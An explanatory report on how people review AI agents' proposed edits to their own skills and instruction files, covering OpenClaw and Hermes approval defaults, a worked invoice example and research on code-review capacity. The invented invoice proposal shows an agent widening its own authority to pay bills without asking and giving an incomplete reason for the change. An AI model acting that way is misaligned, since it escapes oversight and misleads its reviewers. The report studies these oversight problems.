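# Human Review of AI Agents' Self-Edits: Capacity and Rubber-Stamping

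## What a person reviews when an agent edits its own instructions

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model carries out a task by taking actions such as reading and writing files, running commands, searching the web or sending messages. The model normally stays the same from one task to the next, and what the agent learns is kept mainly as written text. Documentation from the AI company Anthropic for its coding agent, Claude Code, describes two kinds of text that load at the start of every conversation: instructions that people write, and notes that the agent writes for itself from its user's corrections and preferences. Some agents also propose changes to their own instructions, and a person approves or refuses each change. This kind of review is new, and its main difficulty is that an agent can draft changes much faster than a person can judge them.

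### Skills, standing instructions and self-edits

A standing instruction file is a plain text file that an agent reads at the start of every session. Programmers usually name it CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md and fill it with build commands, conventions and rules for every task. For *Agent READMEs*, Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 2,303 such files from 1,925 software projects and found that they grow through frequent small additions and seldom shrink.

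A skill is a stored file or folder of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads when a task calls for it. *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) represents a skill as a triple S = (M, R, C), where M is the main instruction document, R is the set of supporting files, and C is the set of conditions under which the agent should use the skill. An edit to any of the three changes the skill. Edits to the conditions are easy to overlook because they can be as small as a reworded one-line description, but they can make the agent use the skill in tasks where it never did before.

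A self-edit is a change that an agent makes or proposes to its own skills or standing instructions. A proposal is a self-edit that the software stores but does not apply until someone approves it.

### From a session to a live instruction

Proposals usually start from something that happened during the agent's work. According to OpenClaw's *Skill Workshop*, the agent program looks for phrases such as "next time" and "remember to", and for corrections such as "that's not what I asked". It can also review finished work, but should then propose a skill only for a concrete way of recovering from a problem or a stable procedure that would save at least two later steps. Users can also ask for a skill directly.

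The resulting proposal contains a description of at most 160 bytes (about two lines of type), the full text of the new or changed skill, any supporting files, and optional notes on the goal and the evidence. OpenClaw stores the text as PROPOSAL.md, which keeps it separate from the live skills. When someone applies the proposal, OpenClaw runs a security scan, saves what it needs to undo the change, and writes the live file. If the live skill has changed in the meantime, the proposal becomes stale. A reviewer can also reject the proposal, quarantine it, or have it revised. The product's settings determine whether a person must approve it.

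Systems also differ in what they show the reviewer. OpenClaw's approval prompt shows the description, the number of supporting files and the size of the text, but the reviewer has to open the text separately. Someone who decides from the description alone is judging the agent's summary of the edit. *EvoAgent* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant for foreign trade that shows the user every file a proposal would write.

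### One proposal, read carefully

The following proposal is invented. It concerns a skill that a company's accounts department uses to process bills from suppliers.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Skill | *supplier-invoices*, shared by five people |
| Old text | If an invoice differs from its purchase order, stop and ask the person who placed the order. |
| New text | If an invoice differs from its purchase order by less than 2%, treat the difference as rounding or currency conversion and schedule the payment. If it differs by more, stop and ask the person who placed the order. |
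| Agent's stated reason | The user corrected an unnecessary question about a currency difference. This change avoids such questions. |
| Session that prompted it | Maria asked the agent to process 14 invoices. It stopped at one from a Swiss supplier, for €415.10 against an order of €412.00. Maria replied that this was just the exchange rate and that it should not ask her about these next time. |

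At a glance this looks like a sensible response to a reasonable complaint. A careful reviewer has five questions to answer before approving it.

Maria's reply supports only one fact in the edit, that the exchange rate caused this €3.10 difference. The agent added the 2% limit and rounding, neither of which appears in the session. The stated reason is accurate but incomplete, so only a reviewer who opens the session will notice the additions.

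The reviewer also checks whether the new rule is too general. Here the agent has turned one invoice from a foreign supplier into a rule for every supplier, including domestic ones, where exchange rates can't explain a price difference. On a €40,000 order, the agent would let through an overcharge of almost €800. A supplier who worked out the rule could add 1.9% to every bill.

A reviewer can't tell from the proposal alone whether the new text conflicts with other instructions. Suppose the company's standing instructions require a named person to approve every deviation from a purchase order, and the new text contradicts that rule. Anthropic warns that Claude may pick arbitrarily between two contradictory instructions, so the agent might pay some invoices without asking and seek approval for others. To find the conflict, the reviewer has to know the other files or read them. Chatlatanagulchai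 and colleagues found that the median Claude Code instruction file in their sample was 485 words long and scored as "difficult" on a standard readability formula, and one session can load several such files.

The reviewer also checks whether the edit widens what the agent may do. This one does, because the agent used to stop at a mismatch and would now spend money without asking, although no permission setting has changed. Other edits widen an agent's powers more formally. A skill in Claude Code can list tools that the agent may use without asking, and Anthropic cautions that a skill can grant itself broad access this way. A skill can also contain commands that Claude Code runs before the model reads the text. The user's permission rules apply to these commands, but Claude Code doesn't ask for approval before running them. Zhang and colleagues write that "Skills are not inert text." In their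 system, a skill can name plugins, which the software attaches when the skill loads.

The reviewer also considers who else will load the skill. Maria can waive questions about her own orders, but four colleagues share the skill and took no part in the conversation. In Claude Code, a skill saved in a personal folder is available in all of one user's projects, while one saved in a shared repository is available to everyone who works there. A standing instruction file has an even wider reach. Every line loads in every session for every engineer in the repository, according to Anthropic's *Steering Claude Code*, which recommends giving the file an owner and reviewing changes to it like code.

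A good reviewer would probably send this proposal back and ask for a narrower rule, limited to foreign currencies and to differences explained by the day's exchange rate. The new text is fewer than forty words long, but to reach that decision the reviewer has to read one old session and at least one other file, and know something about how the company buys things.

### Why this differs from reviewing code

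Automatic checks usually catch some of the errors in program code before a person reviews it. A compiler, which translates source code into something a computer can run, rejects code that breaks the rules of the programming language. A type checker flags mistakes such as adding a date to a price. Instructions written in English have no equivalent check, so a skill loads normally even if it contains a false sentence. The automatic checks that self-edits do pass mostly concern size, file paths and security. Zhang and colleagues wrote 55 unit tests for their proposal mechanism, covering matters such as whether the software applies exactly the copy the user saw, but they did not evaluate how the changes affect the agent's work.

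The effect of an instruction also depends on the model that reads it. Anthropic describes its instruction files as context that Claude tries to follow, with no guarantee of strict compliance. One model may apply an instruction sensibly, while its successor applies it too literally or ignores it. The reviewer therefore has to predict how the current model will respond to an edit, and that prediction may not hold once the model is replaced.

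Even specialists with test suites can mispredict how a change to an agent's instructions will affect its work. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* recounts that in April 2026 the company added two sentences to Claude Code's built-in instructions to make the agent less wordy. The sentences limited text between tool calls to 25 words and, for most tasks, final answers to 100 words. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. After users complained of worse results, engineers ran a broader set of tests while removing lines from the instructions one at a time, and one test showed a 3% drop for two different models. The company withdrew the sentences four days after release. People wrote these sentences, but an agent could easily have proposed them after a user complained about long answers.

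Another example, though not one of self-editing, comes from the chatbot Grok. Simon Willison (2025) quotes an account in which investigators traced Grok's undesired responses on 8 July 2025 to three lines of instruction. A reviewer could approve one of those lines in good faith: "Understand the tone, context and language of the post. Reflect that in your response."

People write up incidents like these because something went wrong. Controlled comparisons give a more mixed picture of what instruction text does. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) ran four coding agents with and without instruction files. The agents followed the instructions well. For example, they used a tool named uv 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it did not. Yet the files did not generally raise the share of tasks the agents solved, and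 they increased the cost by more than 20% on average. Files written by a model did significantly worse than files written by the projects' own developers, though the model generated these files whole, rather than adding short corrections after a session. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) also detected no gain in correctness across three Python projects, but one way of supplying the context did cut wasted test runs. So a single sentence can reliably change what an agent does in many later tasks without improving the results, and a reviewer cannot tell whether it will improve them just by reading it.

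The reviewer of a self-edit does have some advantages. Anyone in the accounts department can read the invoice rule, whereas not everyone there could read a program. Undoing a change is also easy, since EvoAgent keeps one earlier version and OpenClaw saves recovery data before it writes. But somebody has to notice the fault first, and by then the agent may have paid the bills. Code review isn't safe either, even with compilers and tests. The same Anthropic account describes a bug that got past the tests and several human and automated reviews.

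### What a quick approval can mean

Review is meaningful when the reviewer understands the change, could reject it, and would detect a bad one noticeably more often than chance. Rubber-stamping is approving a change, whether good or bad, without an examination that could have led to rejection.

An approval given after three seconds looks the same from the outside whatever its cause. The reviewer may have been inattentive. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion instead of checking for oneself, produces such approvals. So does alert fatigue, in which people respond less to warnings as the warnings become more numerous, repetitive or irrelevant. Approval fatigue is the same decline in response to repeated requests for approval.

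A quick approval may also reflect justified trust. Suppose an agent has proposed eighty changes to how it writes dates, and the reviewer read the first fifty closely and found nothing wrong. For the eighty-first, she checks only that it still concerns dates. This brief check counts as an examination because it could lead her to reject the change. Her trust is based on the agent's record with date changes, so it doesn't justify approving a change to payments without examining it.

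A reviewer may also know that an edit deserves ten minutes but not have them, because forty others are waiting and a manager is asking why the queue is so long. Prompts designed to hold attention will do little for this person, who needs fewer proposals or more time. The reviewer in the date-format example needs no remedy. If an organisation treats every fast approval as carelessness, it will slow down its best-founded decisions without helping its overloaded staff.

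### Why the approval rate cannot settle it

Three quantities describe a reviewer's performance. Prevalence is the share of proposals that are bad. The detection rate is the share of bad proposals the reviewer rejects, and the false rejection rate is the share of good proposals the reviewer rejects. In the invented counts below, two people receive the same 200 proposals, of which 20 are bad. One person reads them, while the other rejects every tenth proposal without looking. The counts are expected averages.

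| | Reader rejects | Reader approves | Non-reader rejects | Non-reader approves |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 20 bad proposals | 15 | 5 | 2 | 18 |
| 180 good proposals | 5 | 175 | 18 | 162 |
| All 200 | 20 | 180 | 20 | 180 |

Bad proposals make up 20 of the 200, a prevalence of 10%. The reader has a detection rate of 75% and a false rejection rate of about 3%. Both rates are 10% for the non-reader, who is therefore no more likely to reject a bad proposal than a good one, which is what "chance" means in the definition of meaningful review. Both people approve exactly 90% of the proposals.

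With p for prevalence, d for the detection rate and f for the false rejection rate, the approval rate is

1 − [p × d + (1 − p) × f].

A company can't tell from its approval rate alone how well its reviewers catch bad proposals, because the rate also depends on how many proposals are bad and how often reviewers reject good ones. The problem gets worse as agents improve. If only 2 of the 200 proposals were bad, a flawless reviewer would approve 99%, and someone who approved everything unread would approve 100%.

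Reading times and written comments help a little, but the reviewer with the date formats has good reason to be quick and leave no comments. Distinguishing justified quick approval from rubber-stamping requires some independent knowledge of which proposals were bad, for instance from planting known errors in the queue or tracing later failures back to the edits that caused them. Such data are scarce for self-edits, so most of the evidence comes from related tasks, such as programmers reviewing one another's code, volunteers checking a machine's suggestions in experiments, and hospital staff responding to alerts. These tasks only partly resemble reviewing the invoice proposal. A drug alert, for example, typically concerns one patient and one prescription, while a bad self-edit affects every later task that loads it.

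## How agent tools queue and approve self-edits

Whether a person sees a self-edit before it takes effect depends mostly on a setting. OpenClaw and Hermes Agent, two agent programs that write their own skills, can both hold self-edits for approval, but both now apply them without approval by default. OpenClaw originally held them by default. Copies of its documentation differ on approval, largely because they date from different months of 2026.

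### The queue OpenClaw built

OpenClaw is an agent program that people run themselves and reach through a browser page, a command line or messaging apps. Its Skill Workshop handles the skills that the agent writes. In its June 2026 launch post, OpenClaw justified human review by saying that a user can ignore one bad answer, but a bad skill can become part of how the agent does all its later work.

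A proposal in this version was pending, applied, rejected, quarantined or stale. New proposals stayed pending through any revisions. Proposals that looked dangerous were quarantined. In the earliest version, the scanner quarantined text that told the agent to ignore its instructions or get around tool permissions, and commands that sent secrets over the network or ran a downloaded script without anyone seeing it first. The invoice rule from the previous section contains nothing like this and would probably have passed.

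The browser page offered two views of the queue. Board view sorted proposals by state and let the reviewer open the text and supporting files. Today view, which OpenClaw described as faster, showed one proposal at a time with buttons to use it, tweak it or skip it. The tweak button opened a conversation in which the agent revised its draft. That option suits the invoice rule, which was better revised than accepted or rejected as written.

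According to the release notes for a later OpenClaw version, *v2026.8.1*, a decision counted only for the revision the person had looked at, so a proposal that changed afterwards needed another decision. Users could also install plug-ins that evaluated proposals. OpenClaw's *Proposal content, support files, and the agent tool* explains that a completed "block" verdict stopped a proposal, but a plug-in that failed to finish did not stop it.

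Silence did not count as consent. If nobody answered an approval prompt before it expired, OpenClaw left the proposal pending and the skill unchanged.

### From asking first to applying first

In May 2026 Skill Workshop was an experimental add-on that users had to switch on. OpenClaw's *Skill workshop plugin* recommended requiring approval at first. It advised against applying proposals automatically where a broad team shared the skills, the workspace held sensitive procedures, or the agent often handled hostile web pages and email. By the end of that month OpenClaw had built the feature into the main program. By default, background learning (looking for lessons without being asked) was off, and the user got an approval prompt if the agent tried to apply a proposal itself. OpenClaw's June documentation had the same defaults.

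The two July pages cover different settings. One gives automatic approval as the default for the agent that the user was talking to, so that agent could apply a proposal during a conversation with no further prompt. The other, OpenClaw's *Self-learning*, states that every learned procedure would stay pending until an operator applied it. That rule governed the background reviewer, a separate run of the model that could write proposals but could not apply them, and which was still off by default.

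Version 2026.8.1, which followed version 2026.7.1 (dated 13 July by OpenClaw, 2026), changed the second default as well. Its release notes list "Make self-learning automatic by default" among the improvements, along with the removal of "redundant" approval prompts. New installations started in "auto" mode, in which the software could create and update its own skills without approval. People who upgraded kept the setting they had chosen.

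In September, OpenClaw's *Self-learning* had a section headed "Why auto is safe to default". It argued that auto was safe because the reviewer's file tools worked only in the folder of learned skills and the run inherited the permissions of the original conversation. But these background edits created no proposal, were not scanned afterwards and left no automatic snapshot to restore. OpenClaw told users to rely on backups and acknowledged that an agent could make an incorrect edit.

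Users could still choose to approve self-edits themselves. OpenClaw's *Self-learning and approval settings* listed two separate switches. Setting the first to "propose" made background learning write proposals. The second controlled whether the agent could apply a waiting proposal without asking, which it could by default. According to an unofficial OpenClaw guide, a user who wanted to review everything had to change both.

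The same guide reports that a test release of 15 October removed the proposal queue, and that the upgrade switched users from "propose" to "off", which stopped background learning without notice. The official documentation supports part of this account, because it describes how to recover proposals that an earlier upgrade had moved to a folder for retired ones. By late November OpenClaw had a "propose" mode again, with a simpler queue of proposals, now called drafts, but "auto" remained the default.

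| Documentation from | Background learning by default | How a self-edit takes effect by default |
|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | Off, along with the whole add-on | A person approves it |
| June 2026 | Off | A person approves it |
| July 2026 | Off | The agent can apply it in conversation without a prompt |
| September 2026 | On | Background edits apply at once, with no scan or saved version |
| Late November 2026 | On | Edits apply at once, after a scan and with the old version saved |

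These pages show a move toward applying self-edits by default. They don't show that human approval had failed, because the release notes don't report how often users had refused proposals or how many bad ones they had let through. Protection did not decline in every respect over the year, since an unwanted background edit was much easier to reverse in November than in September.

### What OpenClaw does now

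OpenClaw queues a background review after ten model iterations in one conversation, then restarts the count. An iteration is roughly one call to the model, so a request that needs several tools uses several iterations. From July to September, all ten had to occur while the agent worked on a single message. Iterations now add up across messages, so a series of short requests can trigger a review that would not have happened under the earlier rule. The count also returns to zero if the agent changes a learned skill while working.

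The review normally starts after 30 seconds of inactivity. The same model then receives the conversation again with one extra instruction, and can use only the tool that manages skills. OpenClaw's *Self-learning* limits the model to one change per review, and only for a kind of task that the user is likely to request again. The change has to be based on a correction to the agent's method, a method that worked after trial and error, or a faulty step in an existing skill. The model is supposed to leave out details of a single order or booking.

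Maria's complaint about the Swiss invoice would probably count as a correction. If *supplier-invoices* were a learned skill, the default mode would then change it without asking her. The browser page would show a row marked "Learned", with a link to the skill and an Undo button. But OpenClaw doesn't post these notices to messaging apps by default, and never posts them to Slack. If Maria only used Slack, she would have to open the browser page to find out that her agent had a new rule about payments.

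She could undo the change if she noticed it in time. OpenClaw keeps the newest ten versions of each skill, so ten further changes to the same skill would remove the copy from before the bad edit. Its log of who changed what, and why, holds 500 entries per agent.

In "auto" mode, the software also makes edits unrelated to new lessons. It archives learned skills that have gone unused for 30 days. Once a day, it can also shorten one oversized skill, after a second call to the model compares the old and new text rule by rule. No one approves either kind of change in advance.

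In "propose" mode, the background review stores its change as a draft, with the full text of the skill and a reason for the change. If the draft alters a live skill, it opens as a diff showing the added and removed lines, which the person can apply or discard. The July prompt showed only a description and some counts. OpenClaw's description doesn't mention a link from the draft to the conversation behind it, so someone reviewing the invoice rule would have to find that conversation themselves.

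Users can also review the drafts in chat. When they type a command, the agent reads every waiting draft together with the live skills, proposes which changes to keep, merges related ones and asks before saving. This could save users a lot of reading, but they hear the case for each change from the agent whose background review drafted it.

"Propose" mode holds back only the results of background reviews. The agent can still edit a learned skill directly when the user asks.

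The default cap on waiting items has stayed at 50, but its effect has changed. In May the add-on kept the newest 50 proposals, so new ones could push out older ones that nobody had read. Now the old drafts stay, and once 50 are waiting, background reviews save nothing new until someone clears a place. Neither version applies waiting edits automatically when the queue is full.

### Approval in Hermes Agent and other systems

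Hermes Agent, made by the AI company Nous Research, has an approval setting for skill changes that is off by default. According to Nous Research's *Skills System*, the agent is instructed to save procedures worth repeating. In practice, it does so after working out a task with several steps, finding a way past errors, or being corrected by the user. A background review can make further changes after a turn. With the setting off, all of these changes go straight into the skill files.

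Hermes can edit more files than OpenClaw's Skill Workshop, which does not change skills written by people. Hermes can modify or delete any skill in its main folder, including those that came with the program. It can also change skills in a shared team folder if the operating system lets it write there. One user's correction could therefore alter the instructions that colleagues load, much as in the invoice example. Nous Research warns that adding a shared folder does not protect it, and recommends file permissions for skills that must not change.

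When the user turns approval on, every creation, edit and deletion of a skill waits in a queue that survives a restart. This includes changes the agent makes during a conversation, because Nous Research considers a skill file too large to review there. The user can list the waiting changes, each with a one-line gist, and open a full diff of any of them. The user can then approve or reject changes one at a time, or all at once by typing "all". None of the documented commands sends a change back with a comment, though a user could presumably reject it and ask the agent to try again.

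Messaging apps show a shortened diff, and Nous Research directs users to the command line or the stored file for the full text. The documented procedure doesn't require users to open the diff before approving a change. A user with 30 waiting changes can approve them all from a phone without reading even the one-line summaries.

Nous Research suggests turning approval on for small models that misjudge what they have learned, for secure environments, or for users who want to watch the agent's self-improvement. Its description of the queue mentions no cap. A separate check on a skill's form warns about problems such as a main file longer than about 24,000 characters, but never blocks a change.

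EvoAgent, the foreign-trade assistant described earlier, has the strictest rule of these systems, requiring the user to confirm every skill change. The more changes the agent proposes, the more decisions the user has to make. At the other extreme, SkillClaw updates its skills every night without a human. Salesforce, the business software company, uses an improvement loop that allows at most five improvements and 100 changed lines. The loop then opens a draft pull request, a packaged change that people can review before it joins the main files. The reviewer gets one bundle of limited size, while a Hermes user gets a list that can keep growing.

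### How many self-edits there are

OpenClaw and Nous Research document their triggers and settings in detail, but don't report how many self-edits an agent makes in a day or a week of ordinary use. There appears to be no published count for any of the systems described here.

Some figures in OpenClaw's documentation are only examples of what the software displays. In July, a status line illustrating its scan of past conversations showed 20 sessions reviewed and two ideas found. A sample output in the May documentation showed one proposal pending, three applied and none rejected. Neither example is evidence of how often users accept proposals.

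OpenClaw says that most background reviews change nothing, but it gives no data, and the statement also describes how the reviewer should behave. The number of drafts does have a rough upper limit, because a review needs ten iterations and makes at most one change. A hypothetical user whose agent runs 200 iterations a day in eligible conversations would get at most 20 background reviews a day, and so at most 20 drafts. If half of those reviews found something, which is more than OpenClaw expects, the queue of 50 would fill in five days. If one in ten did, two drafts would arrive each day and the queue would fill in 25 days.

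The limit excludes edits that the agent makes during a conversation, and OpenClaw gives no maximum for those. The older scan of past conversations could produce at most three proposals per run. Its replacement is an ordinary chat session, in which the agent decides how much to read and how many changes the evidence justifies. The description of Hermes's background reviews gives no threshold from which to estimate a limit.

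The histories of instruction files are the nearest available record of how many self-edits are waiting for a reviewer, but they don't contain that number. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues found that such files grow through frequent small additions, which at least suggests that this kind of text changes often. However, a project's history includes only the changes that people kept, not the proposals that they rejected or never opened. A developer may also have typed an addition to a CLAUDE.md file by hand.

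### Whether anyone reads the queue

A default setting is weak evidence of what users do. OpenClaw's August release let existing users keep their earlier choice, so some may still have had background learning off. Others may have chosen "propose" deliberately. OpenClaw's documentation gives no figure for how many people use each mode, and Nous Research gives none for how many turn approval on.

Even in "propose" mode, users have to remember to check for new drafts, because OpenClaw does not announce them. Drafts appear only in a list on one page of the browser interface, or when the user asks for them in chat. A user might turn the mode on, feel safer and never check. After 50 drafts, the only sign of the backlog would be that background learning had stopped.

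The records OpenClaw describes would not show how carefully a user reviewed a draft before approving it. Its log records who made each change, and it lists an applied draft as a change by the user, whether that user studied the diff for ten minutes or pressed Apply at once. The list of drafts includes the time each one arrived, but comparing that with the approval time would show only how long the draft had waited, not how long anyone spent reading it. To estimate reading time, an organisation would have to record when a reviewer opened the diff and the conversation behind it, and neither OpenClaw nor Nous Research describes such a record.

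## Measured limits of code review

Researchers have tried to measure how much code programmers can review before they start missing defects. The best-known advice from that work is to review 200 to 400 lines of changed code at a time, for no more than 60 to 90 minutes. These limits come mainly from one study by a company that sells review software. The study never established how many defects the reviewers missed, so the limits are not a reliable measure of review capacity.

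### The Cisco study

In May 2006 the software company SmartBear finished a ten-month study at the network equipment maker Cisco Systems. According to SmartBear's summary, published by CM Crossroads, 50 developers on three continents reviewed every change to a conferencing product before it entered the shared code, completing 2,500 reviews that covered 3.2 million lines. The developers used SmartBear's own review program, which logged the size of each change, the hours spent and the defects reported. Jason Cohen, who wrote the book that reports the study in full, founded SmartBear, according to an interview in Dr. Dobb's.

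Reviewers reported far fewer defects per line when a change exceeded 200 lines. SmartBear therefore called 200 lines a good limit for one review and 400 the absolute maximum. It said reviewers should read no faster than 400 to 500 lines an hour, and concluded that a reviewer going faster than 1,000 lines an hour probably isn't looking at the code at all.

SmartBear counted as a defect any change to the code that would not have happened without the review, according to *Smart Bear, Cisco, and the Largest Study on Code Review Ever*, in which Conley, an outside programmer, summarizes the chapter behind these numbers. The program's defect log wasn't reliable enough, so SmartBear drew 300 of the 2,500 reviews at random and counted defects from their discussions. The average was 32 defects per 1,000 lines. Reviewers found no defects in 61% of the sampled reviews, which leaves about 117 reviews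 with at least one.

SmartBear's own summary also mentions a sample of 300, but describes it as reviews in which the author had added explanatory notes for the reviewer. Neither account makes clear whether these were the same 300 reviews, which matters because reviews with such notes had unusually few defects.

The time limit rests on a weaker argument than the line limit. SmartBear reasoned that reviewers should stop after an hour because they should read at most 400 lines, at no more than 400 lines an hour. But 400 lines an hour is a maximum speed. A careful reviewer who reads 400 lines at half that speed needs two hours, and the argument gives no reason to stop halfway. SmartBear also cited its own data and a general belief that concentration fades after 60 to 90 minutes. In *Review of a book that reviews (code) reviewing*, MacIver (2016) suspected that the line limit might instead follow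 from the time limit. It would if most people can't review much more than 200 lines an hour well and tire after an hour.

The study also did not assign the same code to both long and short reviews, or to both fast and slow readers, so large changes may have differed from small ones in more than length. The 2,500 reviews covered 3.2 million lines, an average of 1,280 lines each, which is more than three times SmartBear's maximum. A few enormous changes probably account for much of that average, and such changes are often mechanical. Renaming one function in hundreds of places can be safer than a difficult one-line repair. A programmer signing as Mark raised this objection in 2013 on the mailing list of OpenStack, an open-source cloud computing project. He wrote that the Cisco report dealt with it only by leaving out changes of more than 10,000 lines.

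### Why defects per line can mislead

SmartBear used the number of defects found per 1,000 lines to judge how effective a review had been. That number depends on two things, only one of which is the reviewer's doing:

defects found per line = true defects per line × detection rate.

Suppose a reviewer finds four of the five defects in a 100-line change, or 40 per 1,000 lines. Her next change is 1,000 lines long, mostly renamed variables, and contains ten defects. If she finds eight, her rate drops to 8 per 1,000 lines, even though she found 80% of the defects both times. This case can't be distinguished in the Cisco data from one in which a long change exhausted the reviewer, because nobody knew how many defects the short or long changes contained.

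The speed limit has another problem. Defects found per line can also be written as

defects found per hour ÷ lines read per hour.

Conley reports that the number of defects found per hour hardly varied with the size of the review. SmartBear told readers to expect about 15 an hour, and 94% of reviews found fewer than 20. If the hourly number stays the same, the number found per line must fall as people read faster. At 15 defects an hour, a reviewer finds 50 per 1,000 lines when reading 300 lines an hour, 30 when reading 500, and 15 when reading 1,000. The calculated figure equals the study's average of 32 per 1,000 lines at about 470 lines an hour. In the actual data, reviewers faster than 450 lines an hour fell below that average in 87% of cases.

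The match is rough, since 15 an hour is a rule of thumb and most of the sampled reviews found no defects. Still, it suggests that 450 lines an hour is about where a smooth curve happens to cross the average, and that there may be no speed at which reviewers suddenly stop seeing defects. Reviewers would still find more defects if they spent longer on the same code.

SmartBear's definition of a defect adds to the uncertainty because it included pointless rewrites that a reviewer talked an author into making. Mäntylä and Lassenius, in *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, sorted 759 defects from 32 industrial and student reviews and found that 75% had no effect on the software's visible behaviour. Fixing them made the code easier to understand or modify. If the same share held at Cisco, a user could notice about eight of the 32 defects per 1,000 lines.

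SmartBear's *Best Practices for Code Review* says that a review of 200 to 400 lines over 60 to 90 minutes should find 70% to 90% of the defects. Calculating that percentage requires the total number of defects, which neither SmartBear's summary nor Conley's notes on the study include.

### Reviews with a known number of defects

One way to estimate the total number of defects is to keep counting them after the review. In the Personal Software Process, a training method for programmers, developers log their defects as they work, including those found after the review. Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, analysed two such data sets, of 371 and 246 programs, to study whether reading speed affected how well reviews removed defects. They controlled statistically for several confounding factors. Their design is much better than that of the Cisco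 study. The programs tended to improve once the developers began reviewing their designs and code. In course data from the same method, *Quality Is Free, Personal Reviews Improve Software Quality at No Cost* (2016) found that developers caught 53% of their design defects in the design review.

However, these developers were checking their own work and already knew what each line was for, so their reading speed is a poor guide for someone who has to figure out what an agent meant. The total is also incomplete, because the log omits defects nobody found.

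Experimenters who plant the defects themselves know how many there are to find. In *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance*, Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli gave 50 developers, 46 of them professionals, three changes to a text editor. The small change showed 31 lines and contained three defects. The two large changes showed 233 lines with ten defects and 490 lines with nine. The researchers compared how often participants caught one kind of mistake, two values passed to a function in the wrong order, that occurred in both the small change and a large one. Participants were significantly more likely to catch it in the small change. This supports the general idea behind SmartBear's limit, but not any particular number of lines. Everyone reviewed the small change first, though, so fatigue may explain part of the difference. Of the 92 people who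 started the experiment, 42 dropped out.

Baum and colleagues also measured working memory, the capacity to hold several things in mind while using them, by having participants remember letters while doing arithmetic. Those with better scores were moderately better at finding defects that only show up when the reader combines several parts of the code, but working memory made almost no difference for defects visible in one place. The researchers had expected grouping related parts of a change together to make review more efficient, but the results were inconclusive, perhaps because they had recruited too few people.

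The clearest evidence on file order comes from *First Come First Served* (Fregnan, Braz and colleagues, 2022). The researchers asked 106 people, most of them software developers, to review a change of five short files totalling fewer than 300 lines. The first and last files each contained a planted defect, and the researchers randomly assigned participants to one of two versions, with these two files swapped between them. In one file, a discount rule left out a group of customers whom the documentation included. In the other, a missing "break", a command that ends one case in a list, made the program add a second surcharge to British orders.

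| Planted defect | Found when its file came first | Found when its file came last |
|---|---:|---:|
| Customers left out of a discount | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Missing "break" | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

The odds of finding the defect in the discount rule were 64% lower when its file came last. The difference for the missing "break" was small enough to be chance. Participants kept the first file on screen for an average of 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1. Most thought the file's position had not affected them. About 73% said this about the discount rule, where position apparently did have an effect.

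The overall detection rate may matter more than the order effect. This change was well within SmartBear's recommended size, yet participants found each defect only about half the time, far below 70% to 90%, and 30 of the 106 found neither. The participants were volunteers reading unfamiliar code for a small donation to charity, and a team that knows its product might do better. Still, the comparison doesn't support the idea that a short enough change is safe.

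Data from real projects support the experiment's findings on attention but provide less evidence about defects. Fregnan and colleagues examined 219,476 pull requests from 138 Java projects and found that later files received fewer comments, even after controlling for file size, the number of commenters and whether the file was a test. In *Does Order Matter?*, Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026) analysed 330,343 pull requests from 182 projects and found that each extra file in a pull request was associated with 8.7% lower odds that any given file would receive a comment. At that rate, ten extra files would correspond to odds about 40% as high.

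Rahman and colleagues also tested whether reviewers miss more bugs in later files. They labelled a file as buggy if the next pull request to touch it fixed a bug there. By this measure, 56.7% of files in first position were buggy, against 61.5% in thirtieth position. The correlation between position and bugs was only 0.022, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The label is also very broad, covering 57% of all files in the analysis, and it doesn't distinguish bugs the earlier reviewer missed from bugs that were in the file long before. The experiment therefore remains the best evidence that order affects detection, and that evidence comes from only one of its two defects. Rahman and colleagues quote the 64% figure as though it applied to bugs in general.

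### What reviewers do at Microsoft, Google and elsewhere

Large companies review code routinely, and finding defects is only part of the purpose. Microsoft and Google review most of their code changes, according to a talk by Bacchelli (2022), who worked on both experiments with planted defects. Fregnan and colleagues summarise earlier studies at the two companies, which found that review spread knowledge through a team and gave its members a shared sense of owning the code. Many review comments ask for clarification or discuss style, so counting them measures discussion as well as scrutiny. In Rahman and colleagues' data, files later labelled buggy had received slightly more comments than the others.

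The changes people review are usually modest. Baum and colleagues chose large changes of seven files each because the median in commercial reviews was close to that. Of the reviewed pull requests Rahman and colleagues collected, about 60% changed five files or fewer, although a quarter changed ten or more. For open-source software, *Peer Review on Open-Source Software Projects* describes experts who review small changes in their own area. People also spread reviewing over the week. Bacchelli cites a 2019 survey by the programming website Stack Overflow in which about 70% of developers spent two to eight hours a week reviewing code.

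These habits matter when comparing the results with self-edits. A programmer at a large company typically reviews a colleague's work, can ask the colleague about it, and has automatic tests that catch some of what she misses. She also benefits from reading changes she approves, because she will have to work with that code later. Reading an agent's self-edits has a similar benefit. Even if Maria approves every change to the invoice skill, she learns from reading them what the agent will do with the next invoice. That is a reason to read proposals even when nearly all of them are good, but it doesn't mean she will catch the bad ones.

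### How far the results carry over to self-edits

A fixed line limit is the least useful of these results for self-edits. At 400 lines an hour, a reviewer has nine seconds for each line. If the new invoice rule from the first section fills three lines on the screen, Maria's colleague would have 27 seconds to check it against both the old conversation and the company's standing instructions. The 200-line upper limit doesn't help either. The median instruction file that Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues measured had 485 words, or roughly 50 lines, so an agent could rewrite the whole file without coming near the limit. Conley quotes a SmartBear recommendation that fits better, which is to spend at least five minutes reviewing any change, even a single line.

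Mark suggested counting the separate logical changes in a patch instead of its lines. For self-edits, this would mean counting the changes in the agent's behavior. The invoice proposal contains at least three. It introduces a 2% tolerance, accepts rounding as an explanation, and lets the agent schedule payments it used to ask about. Even this count leaves out the text a reviewer has to read outside the edit, and for a short edit, reading that text can easily be most of the work.

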